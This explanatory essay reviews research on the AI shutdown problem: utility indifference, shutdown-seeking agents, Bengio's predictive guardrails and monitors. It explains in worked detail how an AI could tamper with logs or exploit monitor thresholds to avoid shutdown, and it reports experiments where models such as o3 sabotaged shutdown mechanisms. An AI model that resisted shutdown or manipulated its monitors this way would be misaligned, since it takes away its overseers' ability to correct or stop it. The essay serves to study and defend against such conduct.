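Another suggestion from online discussion is to give the two cases fixed weights. The AI might give 90% of the weight to its prospects if it continues and 10% to its prospects if someone shuts it down, whatever the real chances. It would then score the obedient machinery at 9 and the other kind at about −91, and it would still gain nothing by changing the chance of shutdown. But it would plan poorly whenever the real chance was far from 10%, and the person who suggested the rule did not know whether an AI able to rewrite itself would keep it.

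### Indifference and sensible bets

No correction can give an AI both *indifference* and *sensible betting*, two properties that developers would probably want. Indifference requires the AI to prefer one option to another if the first is better both given shutdown and given continuation. Sensible betting requires the AI to prefer the option with the higher expected utility when two options carry the same chance of shutdown.

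A short proof shows that the two conflict. Suppose an AI can spoil or clean up the evidence about itself and can bet on whether it will be shut down, with a fee of 0.1 on bets that are likely to win.

| Option | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if it continues | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: spoil the evidence, bet on continuation | 90% | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B: spoil the evidence, bet on shutdown | 90% | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
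| C: clean up the evidence, bet on shutdown | 10% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| D: clean up the evidence, bet on continuation | 10% | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Sensible betting requires the AI to prefer B to A and D to C. Indifference requires it to prefer C to B and A to D, since the first option in each pair is better by 0.1 whether or not a shutdown follows. To meet both requirements, the AI would have to prefer B to A, A to D, D to C and C to B, which is circular. A similar case exists for any goal that distinguishes between at least two outcomes.

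An AI with utility indifference does not bet sensibly on its own shutdown. It would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if it continues and destroys a million paperclips if it is shut down, even if shutdown were almost certain. An AI with the causal version of utility indifference would accept the same bet. More realistically, an AI with a 90% chance of being shut down this week would still start a project that is useless unless the AI can finish it.

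The result doesn't show that the shutdown problem is unsolvable, and sensible betting may be the wrong thing to want. One critic imagined an AI trying to raise human intelligence. It could run careful studies or release a virus that raises intelligence but also makes people love the AI. If neither plan carries any real risk of shutdown and the virus works faster, sensible betting requires the AI to choose the virus.

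### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley proposes getting around the theorems about useful agents by training agents to have preferences only between *trajectories*, or complete runs, of the same length. Such an agent might prefer making five paperclips to four in a two-day run, but have no preference between any two-day run and any three-day run.

Thornley argues that a competent agent of this kind won't accept a loss to change how long it runs. In one example, an agent that allows shutdown makes 1 paperclip if the shutdown comes early and 3 if it comes late. Resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip in each case but raises the chance of a late shutdown from 10% to 90%. An ordinary agent resists, because that raises its expected total from 1.2 paperclips to 1.8. Thornley's agent compares its options separately for each shutdown time. It allows the shutdown because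 that gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 if the shutdown is early, and 3 instead of 2 if it is late. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't accept a loss to make the evidence look better to a forecaster.

A compensated agent can still manage the news by committing in advance to something that makes it more likely to run for longer if the news is good. Suppose good news has a 50% chance and would let the agent earn 5 instead of 2 if it ran for longer. The agent always runs for longer after bad news but has only a 20% chance of doing so after good news, which building a robot in advance would raise to 80%. In the cases where the agent runs for longer, the robot raises its average earnings from 2.5 to 3.33, so the agent builds the robot if it is free but not if it costs 1. Thornley expects such commitments to cost enough to deter most agents, and expects an agent that does make one to choose the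 cheapest method, which people would probably notice. This is less reassuring when the forecaster reads logs, because a script that edits logs takes almost no effort to write and may be hard to spot.

The threat of shutdown can't deter an agent that doesn't care how long it runs. Such an agent will steal for a slightly larger gain today even if that makes a shutdown tomorrow very likely. The coding assistant that could not recognise tests behaved well only because misconduct would have ended its deployment, and utility indifference would remove that motive too. Thornley replies that operators can shut the agent down and retrain it not to steal.

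*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that the approach makes agents much less useful. It examines agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained to collect coins in small grid worlds, with rewards for varying the length of their runs. In one world, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button to reach more coins, whereas an agent of Thornley's kind presses it only about half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. Thornley expects agents in the real world to behave less randomly, because every option there leaves some chance of every run length. But such an agent would still give up nothing to keep running, even when its users wanted it to.

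### Agents that want to be shut down

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson propose giving an AI shutdown as its only final goal. People lock the shutdown button in a safe and offer the AI access to it in return for useful work. If the AI learns to hack, it hacks the safe and switches itself off, so its goal works as a tripwire.

An AI compensated enough to prefer shutdown gains by making the forecast more alarming. Goldstein and Robinson argue that successful manipulation merely gets the AI switched off, after which people can start again. Commenters replied that the quickest way for an AI to get switched off may be to cause or threaten serious harm, and that failing catastrophically is often easier than finishing a hard task. This objection is strong when a forecast decides whether to shut the AI down, because even a weak AI can make itself look alarming.

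As a possible remedy, Goldstein and Robinson mention having two kinds of shutdown, a "happy" one that the AI wants and a "sad" one that it wants to avoid. If alarming forecasts led to the sad kind, the AI would try to prevent them instead of causing them, and the original problem would return.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) develops the idea with two nested sandboxes, or closed computing environments. The AI's main goal is to shut down, and its secondary goal is to be helpful. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability should be able to get out and reach the shutdown button just outside. For example, it could get out by visiting a particular website once, or by solving puzzles about other people's thoughts that are easier than manipulating a real person. An AI able to deceive its forecaster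 cleverly would then have a quicker way to shut itself down.

Conitzer shows that developers would never create a dangerous AI if four assumptions held:

- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build a stronger one.
- That AI immediately escapes and presses the button.
- The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

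Conitzer calls these assumptions strong, and doubts in particular that people would stop rather than reinforce the inner sandbox and try again. Another problem with the design is that an AI too weak to solve the puzzles can still misbehave until a forecaster recommends shutting it down.

### Ranking safety above the task

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* replaces the single utility function with five, in order of importance: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. They are weighted so that gains in a less important one cannot make up for violating a more important one.

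Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 and has a weight of 1, the score for avoiding irreversible effects runs from −1 to 0 with a weight of 50, and truthfulness has a weight of 60. A lie changes the truthfulness score from 1 to −1, which lowers the weighted total by 120. It could add at most 50 + 20 = 70 through the scores for irreversible effects and the task. Because the value of the task is capped, the stakes can't rise high enough to outweigh the penalty for lying, as they can with an ordinary dislike of deception. Nayebi proves that in a one-step game the best policy is to wait for the human's decision, leave the off switch alone and say only true things, even if the human knows less than the AI. Later theorems extend the guarantee to many steps and to agents that create other agents, a case that utility indifference doesn't cover.

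*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also studies an AI that can block or cause its own shutdown. It treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose utility doesn't depend on the task. A utility is non-Archimedean when no amount of one good can outweigh another, and Nayebi's weights approximate this.

Of the three alternatives, Nayebi's comes closest to prohibiting the manipulation of a forecast directly, but it prohibits only false statements. An AI that tells a forecaster only the flattering facts still gets the full score for truthfulness. The one-step guarantee for a trained system also assumes that the learned utilities are nearly right in every possible situation, including the unusual ones where manipulation benefits the AI most. Nayebi acknowledges that the problem then becomes collecting training data that covers enough cases.

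### When an AI should raise the alarm

Soares and colleagues, like Thornley, want an AI that never tries to cause its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops that requirement, because encouraging a shutdown may be desirable when the AI's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. If an AI discovers a fault in itself that its forecaster has missed, most operators would want it to report the fault, even though this would make the forecast less favorable. An AI that is indifferent to shutdown has no reason to report the fault, and would not do so if reporting took any time away from its work.

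The paper also argues that an AI might prefer to continue in general but prefer to stop once someone asks it to, as a dog wants to eat food it has found but drops it on command. As in the off-switch game, the request carries information, and an AI that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. This is a good reply to the claim that capable AIs will resist shutdown whatever people say, but it is less helpful with forecasts, because an AI can influence the forecast before anyone has a reason to ask it to stop. In an online discussion of indifference, one participant pointed out that an AI that wants to stop only when its users want it to has a reason to keep them from ever wanting that.

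Operators would therefore want the AI to care whether the forecast is accurate, not just to be neutral about the result. None of the three alternatives gives it that motive. Thornley's agents would not give anything up to correct a forecast in either direction, and shutdown-seeking agents would report invented faults as well as real ones. Nayebi's agents would be truthful if they answered, but they would score just as high on truthfulness by saying nothing.

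## Monitors that stop an AI when predicted harm is too high

Compensation schemes try to change what an AI wants. Operators who can't do that can still check what the AI does. A guardrail, for example, blocks an action or answer, or stops the AI altogether, when the predicted harm is too high. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who directs research at the nonprofit LawZero, has worked with several teams on a guardrail whose predictor has no stake in what it predicts.

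### Heeding the most worried plausible theory

A guardrail needs a probability of harm, but the true probability is unknown. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people whose theories of the world all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member and underestimate the harm. The committee avoids this if it always uses its most worried member's estimate, which is at least as high as the correct one.

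Some theories fit the data better than others, so a Bayesian predictor gives each one a *posterior probability*, which is its plausibility in light of the data. Suppose three theories remain about an action that an AI proposes:

| Theory | Plausibility | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| B | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| C | 5% | 40% | 2.0% |

The average prediction, weighted by plausibility, is 3.2%. The paper's cautious rule instead picks the theory with the largest product of plausibility and predicted harm, which is C, and uses its prediction of 40%. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the prediction chosen this way is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof assumes that the true theory was among the original candidates and that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source.

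Observations of an AI that learns and reacts are not independent draws, so the paper uses another rule for them. The rule goes through the theories from most to least plausible and keeps each one that holds at least a share α of the plausibility counted so far. It then uses the highest prediction among those. In the example, it drops C and reports 2% if α is 10%, but keeps C and reports 40% if α is 4%. The guarantee holds at all times with probability 1 − δ, as long as α is smaller than δ times the true theory's plausibility before any data came in. If that plausibility was 1% and the operators want 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.05%, so they must take into account theories with a plausibility of about one in 2,000.

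In a small simulation, an agent chose among ten options with unknown payoffs, and any payoff above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With a low α, the guardrail was so cautious that it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. With a high α, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories. Even a guardrail given the true probabilities often failed to prevent an explosion when it allowed a 10% risk per action, because 25 such actions in a row carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

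### A threshold on added harm

The 2026 design, called Scientist AI, compares the predicted chance of harm if the system releases an output with the predicted chance if it abstains. Bengio and colleagues measure the difference in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of harm. The guardrail withholds the output if releasing it raises the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold.

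Suppose the threshold is 1 and abstaining leaves a 1% chance of harm, which is −4.60 in log-odds.

| Estimated harm if the action goes ahead | Log-odds | Excess over abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.94 | 1.65 | Block |
| 2.8% | −3.55 | 1.05 | Block |
| 2.6% | −3.62 | 0.97 | Pass |
| 2.5% | −3.66 | 0.93 | Pass |

The cut-off is at about 2.7%. Evidence that lowers the estimate from 2.8% to 2.6% therefore allows the AI to keep running, while evidence that lowers it from 50% to 5% does not. For an AI that wants to keep running, a slight improvement in its logs may matter only if it brings the estimate below the cut-off.

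A threshold of 1 allows an action to multiply the odds of harm by up to about 2.7, so the risk it permits depends on the risk of abstaining. If abstaining carries a 20% risk, the guardrail allows actions with a risk of up to about 40%. Bengio and colleagues assume that abstaining is the cautious choice, and note that situations where it is risky need a separate analysis. Shutting down an AI that runs a power grid is one such situation. The AI benefits from a lower estimate of the harm it would do and from a higher estimate of the harm from shutting it down. If the estimated risk of shutdown rises from 1% to 2%, an action with an estimated risk of 5% has an excess of 0.95, which is below the threshold, so the guardrail allows it.

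The guardrail also compares releasing each output only with withholding that one output, so the comparison leaves out risks the system has already taken. If five actions in a row each add 0.9 to the log-odds of harm, each one passes, but together they raise the chance of harm from 1% to about 48%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment, measured against abstaining throughout. They acknowledge that checking single outputs doesn't guarantee that the deployment will stay within this limit, and that designers would have to establish how the small risks combine.

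### Training the predictor without feedback

A guardrail is only as trustworthy as its predictor. In the earlier shutdown lottery, a forecaster exaggerated the risk because its score depended on outcomes that its own forecasts had changed. *Consequence-invariant training* rules out this kind of scoring.

1. Developers assemble a dataset and fix it before training. They label each record either as an observed fact, such as an instrument reading, or as something that someone said. An AI's claim that it deleted no files goes in as "the AI claimed that it deleted no files".
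2. The predictor learns to match the probabilities that follow from this dataset and a set of initial assumptions. Its training loss reaches zero only when it matches them exactly.
3. The predictor may learn to forecast what its own published answers would cause. But training never favours it for causing one result over another, even if that result would make its forecasts more accurate.
4. What happens after deployment does not feed back into the current training run. Developers may add it to a larger dataset and train a new predictor later.
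5. Developers choose among saved versions of the predictor, known as checkpoints, by their performance on the fixed dataset and never by how well their forecasts turned out in use.

These rules exclude reinforcement learning on real-world results. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that avoiding reinforcement learning is part of the approach. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over many answers. It never learns from the period when people use it, so, unlike a counterfactual oracle, it doesn't need any of its answers erased.

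Bengio and colleagues also state the idea formally. Training must treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike, for any relabelling of future events that the initial assumptions treat as equally likely, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. A reward for making coins land heads would violate this requirement, because equal treatment would mean rewarding the relabelled version for making them land tails.

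In one of the paper's examples, a counter moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. A predictor with the required symmetry can't steer the counter towards +10 from every starting point, since it would have to steer it towards −10 in the mirror-image cases. It could still steer the counter towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The condition's protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries exist, which the paper does not analyse. Shutdown and continuation lead to very different futures, so swapping the two would not normally count as a symmetry. The authors also concede that the condition is hard to test from outside.

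### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training that never rewards influence could still produce a harmful predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, over the whole deployment, by more than a chosen limit. Their main theorem is:

chance that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The two factors, R and C, are defined by sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, when the predictor is random. C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. After training, the dangerous share of each band is therefore at most C × R. The overall chance of a dangerous result is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C × R. For example, if at most one predictor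 in a billion is dangerous in every band before training, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of a dangerous result is at most one in a million.

The inequality is a theorem, but the claim that C × R is small rests on informal arguments, and nobody can calculate either number in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all. The theorem does not assume independence, and they offer this calculation as an illustration. It is a weak guide to R because errors in a neural network often share a cause. A predictor that gave too much weight to one kind of log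 could make the same mistake 10,000 times. The paper's appendix allows for a version of this problem, in which dangerous predictors may be much more common if harmful errors barely affect the training loss.

The argument also covers only harms that require many errors or very large ones. A shutdown can depend on a single forecast, and a small error can reverse the decision if the forecast is near the threshold. If one underestimate could keep a catastrophic AI running, there would be no reason to expect dangerous predictors to be rare.

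The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by coincidence. Researchers could refute a proposed value of R by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but a failed search would not confirm the value. The paper also gives a weaker result that does not rely on these assumptions, which is that as a predictor approaches the ideal probabilities, deploying it becomes as safe as using the ideal probabilities. Relying on this result still assumes that a guardrail with ideal probabilities would be safe enough.

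### Objections and limits

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the work as a formal safety case, but Bengio and colleagues exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, inputs designed to mislead the predictor, and interactions between several predictors. They also measure safety by what the dataset supports, not by what is true, so even a perfect predictor will miss a hazard if the dataset contains too little information to reveal it. The paper sets requirements for the labelling system but does not supply a finished one, and it reports no experiments with a trained predictor.

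One objection is that any sufficiently capable system trained to reduce its errors will learn to influence the world. The paper replies that this kind of training doesn't reward influence, and that a hidden goal would have to appear as a pattern of wrong answers, which the training loss penalises. This answers the worry about what training rewards, but it is less convincing about goals that arise for other reasons, since it again depends on dangerous patterns being rare. The paper also proposes that the predictor support its answers with explicit statements that people can inspect, but concedes that the predictor might hold beliefs it can't put into words.

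Another objection is that a system without goals can't compete with one that runs experiments and uses tools. Bengio and colleagues answer that separate software, called the *scaffold*, can do the planning, and that developers can audit it. The scaffold may get proposals from an untrusted AI and use the predictor only to check them.

### Choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts

The scaffold also chooses among forecasts that would each be correct once announced. People write the rule for this choice, and its audited criteria can include how well a forecast fits the fixed data or how little harm it would lead to. Heitzig's oracle avoids the choice by reporting a set of probabilities.

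In the earlier example of managers who back a shutdown if they expect one, shutdown forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 were both self-fulfilling. Suppose the predictor estimates a 6% risk of an incident if it announces 0.1 and a 2% risk if it announces 0.9. A rule that prefers less harm selects 0.9, and the managers will probably shut the AI down. The AI would gain by getting the 6% estimate below 2%, because the rule would then select 0.1. It could no longer change the result by influencing the predictor's initial guess, as it could when the predictor learned by repeated correction.

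When a hard threshold leaves no forecast that would be correct, publishing the closest one can keep an AI running that the operators wanted to stop. Suppose an AI has a 30% risk of causing harm, and its operators stop it at any forecast of 20% or more. A forecast of 19% is wrong by 11 percentage points, because the AI keeps running and the risk stays at 30%. Forecasting 20% stops the AI and removes the risk, so that forecast is wrong by 20 points. The closest forecast is therefore just under the threshold.

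Whether the guardrail prevents this depends on what the operators would do without a forecast. If they would keep the AI off, publishing the 19% forecast raises the risk from almost nothing to 30%, so the guardrail withholds the forecast. If they would let the AI run anyway, publishing the forecast adds no harm, so the guardrail allows it.

### A monitor without a stake can still be wrong

A predictor with no motive to mislead can still be inaccurate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested guardrails in which one language model predicts the consequences of another's actions. The predictors were ordinary language models, not Scientist AI, and the same model usually played both roles. On office-style computer tasks, blocking risky actions raised the safety scores of all four agents by 3 to 10 points out of 100. It also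 required processing 6.3 times as much text, and one agent's task completion fell by 8 points. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose from 20% to 33% for one agent and fell for the other three.

The predictors often had high overall accuracy but missed many of the risky cases. If 2 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is 98% accurate. Several predictors were also much worse at spotting risks more than one action ahead, which matters for shutdown because operators want to know what an AI will do over weeks or months.

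Zhao and colleagues then replaced one agent's forecasts with their opposites. The agent's safety score rose from 85 to 90, but its task completion fell from 82 to 14. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to do harm, so a good safety record is weak evidence that a guardrail predicts well.

### The judged system keeps its stake

Consequence-invariant training changes the monitor's incentives, but not those of the AI it judges. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, say that the training removes the predictor's incentives to manipulate people or conceal information, and they place the pursuit of goals in the scaffold outside the predictor. If the AI in the scaffold prefers to keep running, its conduct can still change the evidence, and through it the forecast, the shutdown decision and the AI's own utility. In the earlier example, making the evidence look better raised an AI's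 expected utility from 4 to 8.1. That gain depends on how the forecast responds to the evidence, whether or not the forecaster has a stake in the outcome.

A good predictor would allow for manipulation, which weakens the incentive without removing it. Suppose 10% of AIs are dangerous. Safe AIs have clean logs 90% of the time. Dangerous ones have clean logs 20% of the time if they leave them alone and 90% of the time if they tamper with them. A predictor that knows all this gives the following probabilities that an AI is dangerous:

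| Share of dangerous AIs that tamper | After clean logs | After suspicious logs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 47% |
| Half | 6.4% | 33% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

The forecasts are correct on average in every row, but in the first two rows an AI with clean logs gets a much better forecast, so the AI benefits from tampering with them. The benefit disappears only in the last row, where the logs have become useless. As long as the forecast depends on evidence that the AI can alter, the AI gains by altering it. An honest predictor will interpret the evidence fairly even if the evidence itself is unsound.

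In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues end their list of open problems by asking how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. A learned predictor makes errors, and an agent that gets more reward when its proposals pass will tend to come to favour proposals whose harm the predictor underestimates, even if the agent never intends to deceive anyone.

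### Records that train the next monitor

The judged system may also influence future monitors, because records from deployment can enter the dataset for a later training run. Bengio and colleagues respond to the worry about manipulated data by pointing out that the current training run doesn't reward the manipulation. That is true of the predictor, but the judged system may still be running when the next predictor arrives. Suppose the system gives up 2 units of utility this year to keep a spotless record, which lowers its chance of being stopped next year from 100% to 50%. If continuing next year is worth 10 units, its expected gain is 5, so the effort is worthwhile if it values next year's utility at more than 40% of this year's. This influence is legitimate if the system goes on behaving well, but it is manipulation if the system behaves well only for the record.

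The labels offer some protection because a false statement by the AI counts only as evidence that the AI made it, and the next predictor can weigh it against all the other evidence. This protection fails if the AI can alter what developers record as observed fact. Bengio and colleagues likewise say that their labels don't rule out attacks that distort the whole dataset or the labelling system.

Work from 2024 describes one way such a monitor can fail. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the records show harm. While the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so the data can't distinguish them. But if an AI does something with a 90% chance of causing harm and also ensures that the records will show none, a clean record has a 10% chance under the first theory and a 100% chance under the second. If the two theories were equally plausible before,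 the clean record makes the second ten times as plausible as the first, and a predictor trained on these records will learn to forecast what the records will show.

The cautious rule helps only before tampering has succeeded, because afterwards the evidence favours the wrong theory. Until then, if α is small enough, the rule very probably still keeps both theories, so it can treat tampering as harmful and block the first attempt.

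Developers could also undermine the training rules by revising the labels or initial assumptions whenever a monitor has stopped too many profitable systems. Each training run would still obey the rules, but over several runs the developers would end up selecting monitors based on the results of deployment.

### Changing what manipulation is worth

The AI still has a stake in the monitor's forecast, so operators have to reduce what it can gain by misleading the monitor. Lu and Bengio propose a monitor that receives copies of the AI's actions, tool use and network traffic through a one-way channel. The monitor never queries the AI or writes to storage the AI can reach, and it reports to people by a separate route.

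Suppose such records cannot be altered and the AI can improve them only by behaving better. If better behaviour lowers the value of continuing by 1, to 9, and cuts the chance of shutdown from 60% to 10%, behaving better is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 to the AI, the same as misleadingly improving the evidence was worth before. The AI still has as much at stake, but this now gives it a reason to behave well. If the records cover only part of the conduct that matters, it has a reason to behave well only in that part.

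Random checks can extend that coverage with fewer resources. Suppose running is worth 10 to an AI, misbehaving adds 2, and the AI gets 0 if a check catches it. Misbehaving is then worth 12 times the chance of escaping detection, which is less than 10 if the chance of detection is above one in six. If each check detects misconduct only half the time, operators have to check more than a third of the time. If misbehaving adds 60, the chance of detection has to exceed about 86%, so random checks are a poor defence against a single act with a very large gain for the AI. They also depend on the AI wanting to continue, because an AI fully compensated for shutdown would lose nothing by being caught.

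Operators can also make the chance of shutdown rise gradually with the estimate instead of using a hard cut-off. With a hard cut-off at 2.7%, lowering the estimate by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 10 to an AI just above the cut-off and nothing to most others. If the chance of shutdown instead rises evenly from zero at an estimate of 1% to certainty at 5%, the same reduction raises the chance of continuation by 2.5 percentage points for every AI in that range, which is worth 0.25. If an AI loses 1 by manipulating the estimate, manipulation is worthwhile only when it lowers the estimate by more than 0.4 points. The gradual rule removes the large incentive near the cut-off but gives many more AIs a small one. It also sometimes stops an AI with an estimate of 2% and lets one with an estimate of 4% run.

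Keeping the estimate secret from the AI has a similar effect without that drawback. If the AI knows only that its estimate is equally likely to be anywhere from 1% to 5%, the same improvement has a 2.5% chance of moving the estimate across a hard cut-off, so the AI again expects to gain 0.25.

Bengio and colleagues mention a risk budget as an alternative to a fixed threshold. Each action uses up part of a total allowance, so the AI gains from a lower estimate every time, even when it is far from any limit.

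### Giving the AI a shared stake

A more direct approach is to train the AI to want oversight when it is useful. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes a game in which an AI decides at each step whether to act alone or ask, while a human decides whether to trust or oversee it. The human can correct the AI or shut it down only if the AI asks. The main theorem applies to games in which one shared quantity tracks what each player gains by changing its own behaviour. In these games, if being asked more often has no separate benefit for the human, then whenever the AI gains by acting alone instead of asking, the human does not lose.

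The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give both players the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Overman and Bayati tested this on a grid with patches of lava that a previously trained AI had never learned to avoid. After an added layer learned when to ask and a simulated human learned when to step in, unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero. The two still intervened in about 28% of steps.

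This gives the AI a reason to want to be judged accurately, which a disinterested monitor cannot give it. But it assumes most of what operators want to achieve. If each player also has a private reward of up to 0.1 per step, and values each step at 99% of the one before, the theorem guarantees only that the human loses at most 40 when the AI chooses to act alone. An AI that values its own survival has such a private reward. For shutdown, the paper's guarantee that oversight won't greatly reduce performance on the original task holds only if stopping is nearly as good for the task as carrying on.

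## What trained systems have done

An AI can stand to gain from a more favourable forecast without ever trying to influence it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish three cases. An incentive is *present* when some behaviour would improve a system's performance, *revealed* when the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* when the system behaves that way. A causal influence diagram can establish only that an incentive is present, so evidence that it is revealed or pursued has to come from experiments.

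### Whether training passes the incentive on

Ordinary training nudges a predictor towards what happened and gives it no credit for changing what happened. Hudson lists four ways in which a predictor could come to steer outcomes anyway:

1. The predictor compares possible forecasts and announces the one with the best expected score, because designers built in such a search or because it learned to search.
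2. Something other than gradient descent selects among predictors, such as competition between companies.
3. The predictor learns only from old records, then has to forecast in a setting where it knows its answers have effects. Its training never settled what it would do there.
4. Developers build powerful models by a method that does not rely on gradients.

Krueger and colleagues tested selection among learners, using two small problems they call unit tests. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and is penalized by the squared error. The honest prediction is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops being random on the next step and becomes trivial to predict. The false prediction adds about 0.25 to the error now but reduces it one step later, much as an oracle might lie this week to make next week's question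 easier.

In the other problem, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The learning algorithm counted only the current reward, so the agent should have defected.

Ordinary learners almost never sacrificed present performance for future performance in either problem. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often sacrificed present performance, even though the reward was the same.

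Learners cooperated even when replacement followed every step, so that selection was based on only one step of reward. Krueger and colleagues think a correlation explains this. A learner that is cooperating now was probably also cooperating one step ago, so it is now receiving the benefit and looks like a good one to copy. An agent using evidential decision theory might deliberately use the same correlation, but this selection process involves no reasoning.

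Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, made the same mistake without any selection among learners. It settled on mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, but this required a contrived starting point. Without it, the agent always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues also tried to remedy this by rotating the learners through separate copies of the problem, so that each learner's sacrifice benefited the next one to arrive. This reduced the unwanted cooperation to nearly the ordinary level, although small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

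The remedy failed in a simulated news service, where users' interests and loyalty changed in response to what a recommender showed them. Selecting the most accurate of 20 recommenders made accuracy rise faster, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The simulation was designed to produce some drift. Selection added to it only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker learners could not find the incentive.

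None of these learners faced a shutdown, but a shutdown policy is a form of selection. Suppose a tenth of a company's candidate models leave tidy logs regardless of how they behave, and these models pass review 90% of the time, while the others pass 50% of the time. If the company builds each new generation from copies of the models that passed, models with tidy logs make up about 17% of the total after one round and 68% after five, even though no model planned it. Consequence-invariant training rules out this kind of selection for monitors, but does not cover the agents they judge.

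### Orders to stop

Experiments on language models have mostly tested one step in the process at a time. Several examine what a model does after someone has decided to stop it.

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They report that some models tampered with the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. OpenAI's o3 did this often, sometimes even after an instruction to allow the shutdown.

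Another team built a similar test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. The team counted the model as complying only if it immediately requested the next problem.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
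| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

With the clearest instructions, o3 and the smaller o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs either. The team concluded that the original result came from ambiguous instructions, which gave the model two orders without making clear which took priority. Gemini's written reasoning supports this, since in a third of the failures without an advance warning it included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. A strong drive for self-preservation should also have produced resistance when the instructions said the model would be wiped, but it didn't. The explanation isn't settled, though. Schlatter and colleagues also tried clearer instructions, which did not eliminate the resistance, apparently because their wording was less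 effective.

Critics replied that ambiguity does not remove the incentive. Gemini had a task, recognised that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing, and looked for a way to avoid the shutdown. That is an instrumental preference, whether or not the model values running for its own sake. The practical disagreement is over how easily operators can remove that preference. The problem is manageable if a better prompt is enough, but the critics doubt that operators can anticipate and forbid every unwanted way of completing a task.

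In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a stop request into recordings of programming work and looked at each model's next response. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature showing whether the request came from its operator. Seven models gave 63,000 responses in all. They failed to comply 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 1.4% in real developers' recorded sessions.

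Before adding the signature check, Biyani and colleagues had run the same requests as plain text. They had also planted fake stop requests in files that the models read during their work, where the right response was to carry on. The results on Terminal-Bench were:

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
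| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
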